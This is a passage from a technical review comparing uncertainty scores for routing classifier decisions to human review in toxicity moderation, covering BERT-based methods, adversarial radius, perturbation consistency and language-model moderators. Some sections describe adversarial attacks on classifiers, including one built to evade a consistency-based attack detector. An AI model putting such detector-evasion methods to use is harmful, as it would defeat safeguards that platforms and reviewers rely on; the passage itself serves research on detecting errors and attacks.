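| Plain BERT | 0.973 → 0.780 | 0.405 → 0.358 | 0.923 → 0.963 |
| Dropout | 0.973 → 0.781 | 0.402 → 0.371 | 0.927 → 0.967 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.974 → 0.785 | 0.405 → 0.348 | 0.923 → 0.963 |
| SNGP | 0.974 → 0.770 | 0.406 → 0.366 | 0.923 → 0.964 |
| SNGP ensemble | 0.974 → 0.775 | 0.416 → 0.366 | 0.923 → 0.963 |

The change of data affected AUROC far more than the choice of method did. All five methods lost between 0.19 and 0.20 of AUROC (the paper's text gives about 0.28, which its table does not support), while the best and worst methods on news comments differed by only 0.015. The deep ensemble had the best AUROC on news comments but the worst error-detection AUPRC, slightly below plain BERT's, and it used ten times as much compute.

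Accuracy probably rose because toxic comments are rarer on the news sites than on Wikipedia. In explaining the rise, Kivlichan and colleagues mistakenly call toxic comments "slightly less rare" on the news sites. By their own counts, toxic comments make up 2.5% of comments there (50,350 of 1,999,514) and 9.6% on Wikipedia (21,384 of 223,549). A later passage in the paper describes the difference correctly.

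Based on the counts, a program that leaves every comment up would be right 90.4% of the time on Wikipedia and 97.5% on the news sites. All five methods are more accurate than this program on Wikipedia but less accurate on the news sites. A classifier can be less accurate than this program only if it wrongly flags more comments than it rightly flags. So if the test comments have the same mix of toxic and non-toxic comments as the whole collection, more than half of the comments that BERT called toxic on the news sites were not toxic.

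On Wikipedia, ordering the review queue by uncertainty instead of toxicity raised collaborative AUROC more than any change of model did, but the results for review efficiency were more mixed. On news comments, ordering by toxicity became more efficient at a review fraction of about 0.02, and the two orders then converged. The most toxic-looking comments are usually toxic, so reviewers who start with them find few errors at first. Further down the queue they reach the doubtful flags, many of which were wrong on the news sites.

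The crossing point for Wikipedia comments is uncertain, because the paper's captions variously give it as 0.02, above 0.1 and about 0.15. For any one model, collaborative accuracy and review efficiency must cross at the same point, since collaborative accuracy is accuracy plus α times review efficiency.

A platform may not want the toxicity queue even where it is more efficient. Reviewers go through every comment the classifier flagged before they reach any toxic comment it missed, so the first errors they find are harmless comments that it would have removed. If a missed toxic comment does ten times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the less efficient queue can easily be better.

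Kivlichan and colleagues also tried focal loss, a training method that gives less weight to easy examples. It raised plain BERT's AUROC on news comments from 0.780 to 0.801, more than any of the uncertainty methods did. It also cut the error rate from 3.7% to 2.1%, which by itself lowers error-detection AUPRC. That AUPRC fell from 0.358 to 0.302, which they treat as a drawback, but error-detection AUROC was almost unchanged, going from 0.941 to 0.944.

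### Later tests on toxic text

Andersen and Maalej tested similar methods without any shift, on toxic Wikipedia comments, film reviews and news topics, and no method was best throughout. They compared a network's ordinary probabilities with 50 dropout passes, with ensembles of five, and with Bayes by Backprop, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. On toxic comments, dropout raised DistilBERT's error-detection AUROC from 0.895 to 0.916, and an ensemble raised it to 0.914. On the other two tasks, neither method raised it by more than 0.003. With a simpler network, dropout did slightly worse than ordinary probabilities on toxic comments.

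Toxicity labels are often disputed, which ought to favour scores that capture data uncertainty. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, combined the two kinds. Their method first uses a feature distance to decide whether a comment is familiar:

- A familiar comment gets its MSP rank among familiar comments only, which keeps it low in the queue.
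- A familiar comment with very high MSP uncertainty gets its MSP rank among all comments.
- An unfamiliar comment gets a weighted average of its distance rank and its MSP rank.

The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for the language model ELECTRA. Lower is better, and the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | MSP | Mahalanobis | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox (toxicity) | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
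| ToxiGen (implicit hate) | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | 112.1 | 101.0 | 95.1 |
| Twitter (hate and offence) | 887 | 913 | 878 |
| ImplicitHate | 380 | 386 | 386 |
| Amazon reviews (sentiment) | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 |

On ParaDetox, distance cut the area by more than half, a gap far larger than the variation between training runs. Most of the other gaps on toxic text were within that variation. The ranking depended on the language model. On Jigsaw, distance beat MSP with ELECTRA but did worse with BERT, where its area was 94.0, compared with 72.9 for MSP. The hybrid avoided the worst failures of both and added less than 5% to the computing time, while an ensemble added 400%. The ensemble was the only method that clearly beat MSP on ImplicitHate and Amazon reviews.

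The hybrid helped least where the test data differed most from the training data. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured the difference by training a second classifier to tell training items from test items. This classifier did best on Amazon reviews, Jigsaw and ImplicitHate, and on those three datasets a version of the hybrid improved on the better of the two scores it combines by less than 2%. The gain was 11% on ToxiGen, where the second classifier could not tell training items from test items at all.

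They suggest that under a large shift most errors come from unfamiliar items, which distance alone detects well. Their Amazon reviews results are evidence against this, since distance did much worse than MSP there. It is more likely that the reviews were unfamiliar but the classifier often got them right anyway, so distance sent many correct decisions for review.

### Scores designed for shifted data

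Liang and colleagues looked for scores that would still work on a mixture of familiar, altered and foreign inputs. They proposed the logit margin and a geometric version of it, which uses distances to the decision boundaries in feature space. Their largest gains came when ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was mixed with corrupted photographs and photographs of objects outside those classes. For one accurate network, replacing MSP with the logit margin lowered AURC from 0.066 to 0.054. It also lowered selective risk, averaged over the most confident 10% of decisions, from 0.052 to 0.003.

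That second figure describes a system that sends 90% of its items to people, whereas the example platform sends 2%. The gains also did not carry over to text. On Amazon reviews from a mix of new and familiar users, AURC was 0.142 for the logit margin and 0.140 for MSP. For a toxic/not-toxic classifier, the logit margin can't improve on MSP because the two produce the same review queue.

Energy and other scores from out-of-distribution detection did worse than MSP on the ImageNet mixture, with an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) of 0.118 for energy. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that a detector trained on artificial examples of unfamiliar text had the lowest AURC of the methods compared when toxic comments from a familiar source were mixed with ToxiGen. The developers of this new method ran the test themselves, and the method needs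 extra training data that the simpler scores do not.

### Recent comparisons with MSP

No score in the recent benchmarks beats MSP by a wide margin everywhere. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many methods on ImageNet and found a single ordinary network "highly competitive" at selective prediction. How the underlying ensemble was built seemed to matter more than how its uncertainty was represented mathematically. Evidential methods, which train one network to output its own uncertainty, did consistently worse than the ordinary network. Deep ensembles clearly beat the ordinary network at spotting images unlike the training data. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cites a benchmark on shifted medical images in which no score was best across settings.

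The nearest thing to a consistent winner comes from Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, who compared 20 scores on five image networks under 77 kinds and strengths of shift. Their own score, CANARY, matched or beat MSP in 382 of the 385 combinations on excess AURC. It starts from the observation that most feature distances repeat what MSP already contains, because both reflect how well the classes separate. CANARY therefore works in three steps:

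1. Remove the directions in which the features vary most, which carry most of the class information.
2. In what remains, measure the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance and MSP to percentiles, and combine their logarithms with a weight chosen on ordinary validation data.

The chosen weight on MSP was between 0.70 and 0.95, so the result stays close to MSP. This may also explain why combining confidence with Gogulapati's simpler distance, which kept the class information, lowered error-detection AUROC from 0.923 to 0.881.

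CANARY's gains are reliable but small. The table shows average error-detection AUROC under shift for three of the networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On the first network, Mahalanobis distance was worse than random. CANARY's largest gain, where MSP was weakest, was only 0.009. By the AUGRC formula, the same improvement on the example platform would mean about 34 fewer errors per 100,000 comments, averaged over all review fractions. Shin and Kim tested only images, so nobody has shown that the platform would get this improvement.

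CANARY also cannot detect a shifted input that looks typical of the wrong class. The input's features are then close to those of correctly classified examples, and MSP is high. Shin and Kim suggest adding a signal that isn't based on feature distances, such as the input's distance from the decision boundary.

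## Scores from sensitivity to small or adversarial changes

The distance from an input to the decision boundary, which Shin and Kim suggest adding to CANARY, has a name: the adversarial radius. It is the size of the smallest change to the input that flips the classifier's decision. In symbols,

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x),

where ŷ(x) is the label the classifier picks for input x, δ is the change, and ‖δ‖ is its size. For an image, δ is a list of changes to pixel values. Its size can be the ordinary length of that list or, more commonly in research on attacks, the largest change to any single pixel. A queue based on the radius starts with the smallest values, because those decisions are the easiest to overturn.

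The definition does not use the correct label, so a tiny change may correct a wrong answer as well as introduce an error. Researchers therefore have to test whether a small radius signals an error, and most of the evidence comes from images.

### When the radius gives the same queue as the margin

A linear classifier with two labels computes one number, w · x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. This number is one logit minus the other, so its sign decides the label and its size is the logit margin. A change δ moves the number by w · δ. The most efficient change of a given length points along w, and it moves the number by ‖w‖ for each unit of length. The shortest change that brings the margin to zero therefore has length

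r(x) = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖.

A linear classifier has the same ‖w‖ for every item, so ranking by radius is the same as ranking by margin. With two labels, MSP and entropy also give this ranking. For a linear toxicity classifier, using the radius would therefore take more computation without changing the review order.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for more than two labels. The distance to the boundary with each rival label is the gap between the two logits, divided by the size of the difference between the two sets of weights. The radius is the smallest of these distances. If "fine" leads "insult" by 2 and "threat" by 3, and the weight differences have sizes 4 and 10, the distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so the nearest boundary is the one with "threat". The margin does not show this because it measures only the gap to the runner-up, "insult".

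A neural network is not linear, but close to any one input it behaves roughly as if it were. Write m(x) for the margin and ∇m(x) for its gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes as each part of the input changes. Then

r(x) ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖.

The gradient now differs from item to item, so the two rankings can differ as well:

| Image | Margin | Gradient size | Approximate radius |
|---|---|---|---|
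| A | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

A and B both have a margin of 2, which with two labels means a probability of 0.88 for the chosen label, so they tie under every score based on the output. Ranking by margin puts C first in the review queue, while ranking by radius puts B first. Ranking by radius is better only if, among decisions with the same margin, the wrong ones tend to have larger gradients.

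### Estimating the radius

Computing the exact radius of a deep network is intractable in general, so researchers estimate it with adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that flip the label. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.2, the radius is at most 0.2. Established methods such as FAB and DeepFool search extensively for the smallest successful change, but they are slow. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) found that detecting errors does not require such precise estimates, and designed two faster estimators, RR-BS and RR-Fast.

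Both estimators fix a direction of change, d, before measuring. They compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's loss on the label it predicted, then set d to move every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises that loss. Finding d takes one backward pass, a run through the network in reverse that computes gradients.

RR-BS searches along this direction:

1. Add a small multiple of d to the image and check whether the label changes.
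2. If it does not, double the multiple and check again, until the label changes.
3. Test the midpoint between the last size that left the label alone and the size that changed it. Keep the half that contains the flip.
4. Repeat the halving until the search has used 25 forward passes, and return the final size.

If a change of 0.08 doesn't change the label and a change of 0.16 does, the next test is at 0.12. The result can be larger than the true radius because a smaller change in another direction may also flip the label.

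RR-Fast replaces the search with a straight-line estimate:

1. Record the logits for the original image.
2. Record them again after a step of 0.01 along d, and divide each logit's change by 0.01 to get its slope.
3. For each rival label, divide its gap to the chosen label by the rate at which the gap is closing. Ignore rivals whose gap is widening.
4. Return the smallest result.

Suppose image B has logits of 3 and 1, which become 2.9 and 1.1 after the step. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.8 over a distance of 0.01, a rate of 20, so the estimate is 2 / 20 = 0.1. Yan and Weng's printed formula reverses the sign of this rate, which would discard exactly the labels whose logits are getting closer to the top label's. With two labels, RR-Fast is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. Computing it takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

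### How the radius compares with MSP

Yan and Weng ran most of their comparisons on networks they had trained to make the radius more informative. This radius-aware training uses a harder version of each image the network currently classifies correctly and an easier version of each image it misclassifies. It is meant to push correct decisions away from the boundary while keeping wrong ones close to it. The table gives results for one such network on CIFAR-10. Lower AURC is better, and the values are multiplied by 1,000.

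| Score | Error-detection AUROC | AURC | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.937 | 2.36 | 952 |
| FAB | 0.963 | 1.27 | 18 |
| DeepFool | 0.958 | 1.42 | 6 |
| RR-BS | 0.959 | 1.60 | 60 |
| RR-Fast | 0.957 | 1.53 | 825 |

All four radius estimates beat MSP, and RR-Fast was faster with little loss in performance. The speed comparison is probably too favorable to RR-Fast, because the MSP baseline in these experiments includes a small tuned adjustment to each image, which needs a backward pass that plain MSP does not.

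The advantage over MSP did not hold on harder datasets. These figures compare RR-BS with MSP on networks that all had the same special training:

| Images and network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, radius | AURC, MSP | AURC, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.937 | 0.959 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 41.1 | 39.1 |
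| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.869 | 0.864 | 69.2 | 67.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.868 | 0.847 | 65.0 | 71.9 |

On ImageNet, the radius was clearly worse than MSP. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without special training, RR-BS had an AUROC of 0.926, against 0.898 for MSP, but its AURC was only slightly better, at 4.1 against 4.4. ODIN, which adds a tuned temperature to the adjusted MSP, had the lowest AURC of the three at 3.5.

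When Yan and Weng kept only the images to which the network gave a high probability, every score became worse at finding errors, but the radius worsened least. They also tuned their method on clean images and tested it on images with 15 kinds of corruption, where it beat the other scores every time. It is unclear how much of that advantage comes from the score and how much from the training.

### Making a classifier robust does not by itself improve the queue

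Adversarial training trains a network on attacked versions of its training images, so that small changes no longer flip its decisions. Yan and Weng tested whether this also makes the radius a better guide to error, using a smaller network, ResNet-18. They also tried the reverse, training the network on images altered to be easier to classify. The radii below are medians, in ten-thousandths.

| Training | Radius, correct decisions | Radius, wrong decisions | Error-detection AUROC |
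|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.9 | 1.7 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.4 | 4.9 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.825 |

Adversarial training roughly tripled the typical radius of wrong decisions and nearly quadrupled that of correct ones. AUROC did not improve, because the wrong decisions also became harder to flip.

Another experiment in the same work found the opposite, so the result does not hold in general. On WideResNet-28, adversarial training raised the radius's AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955, and the reversed version raised it to 0.950. Radius-aware training reached 0.959, but its lead over ordinary adversarial training was smaller than the variation between runs.

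Adversarial training can also make the radius unnecessary, because the logit margin can then rank images in a similar order. Ngnawé and colleagues took 32 adversarially trained image networks, used a strong attack to estimate the radius of every test image, and compared the ranking by radius with the ranking by logit margin. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of items and 0 when they agree on half. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, and 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. A correlation of 0.75 means that the two scores put about seven pairs in eight in the same order.

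They call a network margin-consistent when the two orders match. They attribute the match to the network keeping distances between images roughly proportional to distances between their internal features, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. The gradient in the approximation above is then about the same size for every image, so dividing by it barely changes the order. For the two exceptions, they trained a small extra network on 5,000 images with measured radii to predict the radius from the features. This raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

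Fragile decisions in a margin-consistent network can thus be found without extra computation, although Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a fragile decision need not be wrong. For a review queue, margin consistency mostly means that computing the radius would add very little.

### Mild changes usually repeat what the margin contains

Instead of searching for the worst change, a system can apply a fixed set of mild ones and count how often the decision survives. This is perturbation consistency. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh used six changes to each image: a rotation of two degrees, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. They recorded two quantities:

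- **Label stability, S,** is the share of the six changes that leave the label alone.
- **Confidence deviation, D,** is the average change in the probability of the top label.

The consistency score is ½S + ½(1 − D), where S is the share of changes that leave the label the same and D is the average amount by which confidence moves. If one change in six flips the label and confidence moves by 0.06 on average, the score is about 0.89. Decisions with higher scores should be more likely to be right.

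A short argument explains why this score may add little. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the image changes. For the label to flip, some rival must overtake the chosen label. The fall in the chosen logit, a, and the rise in the rival's, b, must together cover at least the margin. For any two numbers, a + b is at most √2 × √(a² + b²), and √(a² + b²) cannot exceed the length of the whole list. So a flip requires

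m(x) ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

An image with a margin of 2 between its top two logits cannot change label unless its logits move a Euclidean distance of at least 1.41. This bound is tight because lowering the top logit by 1 and raising the second by 1 moves them exactly √2, or about 1.41, and makes them equal.

Whether a label flips therefore depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on how the logits move. According to Kalita and Singh, if these movements are unrelated to whether the decision is right among images with the same original logits, then no score that combines the logits with S and D can rank errors better than the best possible score from the logits alone. By the same reasoning, the adversarial radius adds nothing if it is unrelated to correctness once the logits are known.

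The condition held almost exactly on unaltered images. Within groups of images with similar margins, the size of the logit movement separated right from wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance. The consistency score therefore did worse than MSP in every family of networks tested. For convolutional networks with frozen ImageNet features and a newly trained last layer, its AUROC was 0.819, against 0.876 for MSP, a difference of 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. For networks trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10, the AUROC gap was 0.016.

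The full consistency score did not solve the problem of confident errors either. Among decisions with a probability of at least 0.90, its AUROC was 0.692, compared with 0.773 for the plain margin and 0.508 for label stability.

On the CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh got more from extra passes by averaging the network's confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of an image than by counting disagreements. Averaging gave an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for MSP. It improves the probability estimate, much as an ensemble does, whereas counting disagreements mostly produces a noisier version of the margin.

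The inequality also provides a guarantee against flips that takes little computation. Kalita and Singh applied the six changes to 1,000 unlabelled images, recorded the largest value of √2‖Δ‖ for each image, and set a cut-off above about 95% of those values. They certify a new image if its margin exceeds the cut-off. If new images resemble the old ones, the chance that an image is certified and yet flips under one of the changes is at most 5%. In practice the rule certified 23% of images, and this failure almost never happened. The classifier was right on 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the rest. Still, the certificate is only a threshold on the margin, so it cannot improve the review order.

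A classifier can also keep the same wrong label when its input changes. On retinal scans, networks that were right on 57% to 66% of images kept their label under more than 90% of the changes. This was partly because some diseases were much rarer in the training data than in the test data. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect by cutting two CIFAR-10 classes to 2% of their training images. The network then recognised those classes only 9% of the time, but their label stability was still 0.82. Toxic comments are rare in most training data, so a toxicity classifier could plausibly miss some of them just as consistently, although this experiment used only images.

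### Noise and attacks are exceptions

The consistency score helped when the corruption had affected the confidence itself. Across all 19 kinds of corruption in a standard set of altered CIFAR-10 images, it was slightly worse than MSP, at 0.828 against 0.835, but on the four kinds of noise it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Testing consistency under blurring alone did better still, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the label changes after blurring, the noise probably produced the original label. Two noisy images can therefore have the same logits but respond differently to blurring, which breaks the condition for redundancy.

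This benefit did not transfer to new kinds of shift. Kalita and Singh trained a small model to combine confidence with the consistency measures, and varied which labelled examples it learned from:

| Labelled examples used to fit the combination | Change in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Every family of corruption except noise | +0.002 |
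| Clean images only | +0.009 |

When they held out blur instead of noise, adding the consistency measures lowered AUROC by 0.046. A platform would therefore need labelled examples of a similar shift, and once it had them, it could also retrain the classifier. Making all six changes stronger was no substitute for such examples, as it lowered the score's AUROC on clean images from 0.903 to 0.755.

The consistency score improved most over MSP on attacked images. A standard attack that changed each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 levels made the networks very confident in wrong labels. MSP separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.37, worse than chance, because the networks were more confident on the attacked images. The consistency score reached 0.83. For ranking errors in a mixture of clean and attacked images, the AUROC was 0.32 for MSP and 0.87 for the consistency score.

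That attacker did not know about the detector. Kalita and Singh then built an attack also designed to keep the new label stable under the six changes. The table gives results for a limit of 4 levels per pixel.

| Weight the attack puts on stability | Attacks that flip the label | AUROC for detecting attacks | AUROC for ranking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Low | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
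| High | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 |

With a high weight, detection failed, and attacked images looked more stable than clean ones. But almost none of those attacks changed the label, so there were few errors to catch. The low weight is more worrying for a platform, because 70% of attacks succeeded and detection was mediocre. The score still ranked errors among the attacked images well, at 0.87. These results cover one attack method on four networks, and a stronger attack might change the label while the image still looks stable. Another defence is to train the classifier itself to reject manipulated inputs.

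### Worst-case changes and mild changes measure different things

The radius results and the consistency results are compatible because an attack moves the image in the direction in which the decision is easiest to change, while a rotation or a little noise moves it in a direction that has no particular connection to the boundary.

Random changes affect the margin much less than worst-case changes when an input has many dimensions. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of fixed length in a random direction typically has an effect about √3,072, or 55, times smaller than the worst case. Image B from the earlier example has a margin of 2 and a gradient of 20. A worst-case change of length 0.1 reduces its margin to zero, while a random change of the same length typically moves the margin by about 0.04 and leaves the label unchanged. Image A's label would also stay the same, so label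 stability would score the two images equally even though one has five times the radius of the other. The six changes that Kalita and Singh used are larger than this and not purely random, but they are not directed toward the boundary either.

The experiments also used different networks. The radius made its largest gains on networks with special training, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the radius mostly failed to beat MSP on AUROC. Neither work tested both kinds of score on the same networks, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the type of change.

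An older experiment comes closer to isolating what the radius adds. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, compared each image with others of similar confidence:

adversarial distance = change needed to flip the label − change expected at that confidence.

They measured the change as the average difference per pixel, and got the expected value by fitting a smooth curve to the whole set of images. A strongly negative distance from the expected value means that an image's label flips more easily than its confidence suggests. The method needs no correct labels. Their attack starts from a heavily distorted image that already has a different label, then moves step by step towards the original while keeping that label. It uses only the classifier's decisions, so it works on a classifier whose internals are hidden.

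They divided the number of errors found by the number that the stated confidence implied. Ten errors among 50 decisions with a confidence of 0.90 would give a ratio of 2, since five errors were to be expected. All three test classifiers had two labels, which makes the results more relevant to toxicity than most image experiments. Bennette and colleagues built a different weakness into each one:

- **Cats and dogs:** the training data had no black cats. After 20 checks, the search had found errors at four times the expected rate, and after 50 checks at more than twice that rate. The other search methods stayed near 1. Many of the errors were dogs with light fur, or dogs on light backgrounds.
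- **Faces:** the network learned from colour photographs but the test used greyscale ones, a covariate shift that cut accuracy from 98% to 81%. Other methods already found errors at nearly twice the expected rate, because the network had become overconfident. Adversarial distance did better still.
- **Shoes:** the network had trained for too long and had overfitted. Adversarial distance again had the highest ratio.

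Here the radius provided information that confidence did not. But it would be a poor way to order a whole review queue, because checking the least confident decisions found more errors in total. It is better suited to a small separate audit of confident decisions, which an ordinary uncertainty queue never reaches. The ratio fell as the search went on, so most of the benefit came from the first few dozen checks.

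### Text has no small steps

These methods are harder to apply to comments because a word, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't be changed very slightly. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient with respect to those numbers is easy to compute, but the nearest point across the decision boundary usually doesn't correspond to any word. An attacker must instead try misspellings and substitute words one after another.

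A small edit can also change the correct label. For example, replacing "finished" with "thriving" in "People like you are why this town is finished" makes a toxic comment harmless. A classifier that labels the original toxic and the edited version harmless is working properly. The small difference between the two versions is not evidence that either decision is wrong.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) ran into both problems in *ADDMU*, where they tried to tell attacked text from natural text, a different task from finding a classifier's natural errors. They noticed that the usual text attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the attacked text close to the decision boundary, where MSP can detect it. They therefore made attacks that continue until the classifier is confident in the new label, with a probability of at least 0.9 on most of their datasets.

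Their own detector combines two measurements:

1. Make 100 copies of the text and hide a random 10% to 40% of the words in each. Average the probability that the classifier no longer gives to its original label.
2. Run the original text ten times with dropout switched on, and compute how much the probabilities vary.
3. Convert each measurement into the share of clean training texts with a value at least as high.
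4. Multiply the two shares. A small product suggests an attack.

A text whose measurements put it in the top 4% and the top 10% would get a score of 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004. The word-hiding measurement is a form of perturbation consistency, although Yin and colleagues call it "data uncertainty", and it is not necessarily high for a comment that annotators disagree on.

The table gives results for BERT on short film reviews under a word-substitution attack. The catch rates are measured at a false alarm rate of 10% on natural texts.

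| Detector | Attacks caught, ordinary → confident | AUROC, ordinary → confident |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64% → 31% | 0.880 → 0.819 |
| ADDMU | 67% → 62% | 0.888 → 0.880 |

MSP's catch rate fell by half when the attack kept going, while ADDMU's fell little. Two other detectors still did better than random guessing on confident attacks, with AUROCs well above 0.5 on film reviews. Yin and colleagues overstate the failure when they describe these detectors as worse than random on the same reviews, because they rely on a score that falls below 50% whenever a detector catches few attacks at the chosen false-alarm rate.

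They then asked people to relabel some of the attacked texts. For one attack on film reviews, the raters thought the true sentiment had changed in 60% of the cases ADDMU missed and in 14% of those it caught. In one missed case, the attack had turned "a bright sheen" into "a bad sheen". The classifier's new label was correct, so there was no error to detect. Any sensitivity score for comments needs the same kind of check, because otherwise reviewers may receive items that the classifier labeled correctly after their meaning changed.

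Cost is a further obstacle. At 110 passes per text, the example platform with 100,000 comments a day would need 11 million passes.

### Program code and language models

Program code, like text, is made of discrete symbols, and its shifts are easy to define. Li, Chen and Yang (2021), in *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, trained networks on Java code for two tasks, naming a function from its contents and filling in missing code. They then tested the networks on later versions of the same software, on other projects and on code by other programmers.

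One of their five scores, mMutate, comes from research on detecting attacks, so they call it adversarial-based. It makes random changes to the network's weights and counts how often the label changes. The input stays as it was, so this score is not an adversarial radius. Li and colleagues conclude that it is more effective at recognising shifted inputs than at predicting errors. The ranges of AUROC show that this holds only in comparison with other scores:

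| Task | Errors, mMutate | Errors, MSP | Shifted inputs, mMutate | Shifted inputs, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming functions | 0.67–0.84 | 0.56–0.87 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Completing code | 0.61–0.67 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.43–0.60 | 0.47–0.59 |

On code completion, mMutate was far worse than MSP at finding errors and about equal to it at recognising shifted inputs, though every score was poor at the latter. mMutate was still better at finding errors than at recognising shifted inputs. The error-finding results come from unshifted code, so they do not show how well mMutate would choose items for review after a shift.

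For language models, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a score that subtracts uncertainty from sensitivity:

score = average change in the output under small rewordings − λ × entropy,

where λ sets the weight on entropy. A high score marks an input on which the model is confident but its answer depends on the wording. That is a reasonable description of one kind of confident error. As an order for the whole review queue, though, the formula has an odd consequence. A comment with p = 0.50 that gives the same output under every rewording has no sensitivity and the highest possible entropy, so it goes to the very back.

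Hiremath and Hiremath also state that their score limits the model's risk under the worst rewording. They start from the largest change that any allowed rewording produces (the supremum), then replace it with the average change, which is never larger and is often much smaller. If nine rewordings out of ten change nothing and the tenth changes the output by 1, the supremum is 1 and the average is 0.1. Replacing a term in an upper limit with a smaller one can make the limit too low, so their bound does not follow.

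None of these works tested its score on moderation data, with or without a shift. A direct test on the CoToMoD benchmark would compare the review efficiency of word-hiding with that of p(1 − p) on the news comments, at the same review fraction. The comparison should also include a probability averaged over the same number of passes, since averaging was what beat MSP on clean images.

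## Confidence scores from language models used as moderators

The classifiers in most of the earlier experiments end in a layer with one output per label. A language model produces text, so a platform that uses one as a moderator has to get its uncertainty score some other way. The platform may put its rules in a prompt to a general-purpose model, or it may use a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

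### Four sources of a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it computes a logit for every token that could come next. At the point where the verdict is due, the system can take the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" and apply softmax to those two alone:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)].

With logits of 4.00 for "safe" and 3.15 for "unsafe", the comment about the town again gets 0.30. The formula uses only these two tokens, so the result would still be 0.30 if the model put 14% of its probability on "safe", 6% on "unsafe" and 80% on words that are not verdicts.

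The system can also ask the model to state its confidence, for instance as a number from 1 to 10. Or it can ask the same question several times with random sampling on and count how often the most common answer appears. With two labels and five answers, that count can only be 3, 4 or 5, so many items tie.

The fourth source is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it reads). Developers can train a probe to predict whether a text is harmful or whether the model's answer is wrong.

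| Score | Access needed | Extra cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | log-probabilities of the verdict tokens | almost none |
| Stated confidence | text output | a few more tokens |
| Agreement between answers | text output | one full run per extra answer |
| Probe | internal activations, plus labelled examples for training | almost none if the model reads the text anyway |

Customers usually cannot see a model's activations, and some providers also hide token probabilities. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) could get only a verdict and a stated confidence from OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-5.4-mini.

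Token probabilities, where available, ranked errors best. Hu gave six general-purpose open models about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Token probabilities had the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) for all six models, and agreement between five answers ranked errors less well. However, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in every case. For Llama-3.1-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.189 for stated confidence and 0.368 for token probabilities.

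Models with almost the same ECE can differ widely in how many of their errors human review would catch. Of the models Hu tested, Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.126 from token probabilities, and OLMo-2-7B had 0.127. If people reviewed the least confident half of the items, they would catch 84% of Qwen's errors but only 62% of OLMo's. Reviewing a random half would catch 50%.

Token probabilities also depend on the wording of the question. Hu's prompt offers option (A) to flag an item and option (B) to leave it. In 12 tests with the letters swapped, four switched from too many false alarms to too many misses, or the reverse. All four used Gemma-2-9B or OLMo. A platform that edits its prompt should therefore expect to reset its threshold.

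### Guard models and misplaced confidence

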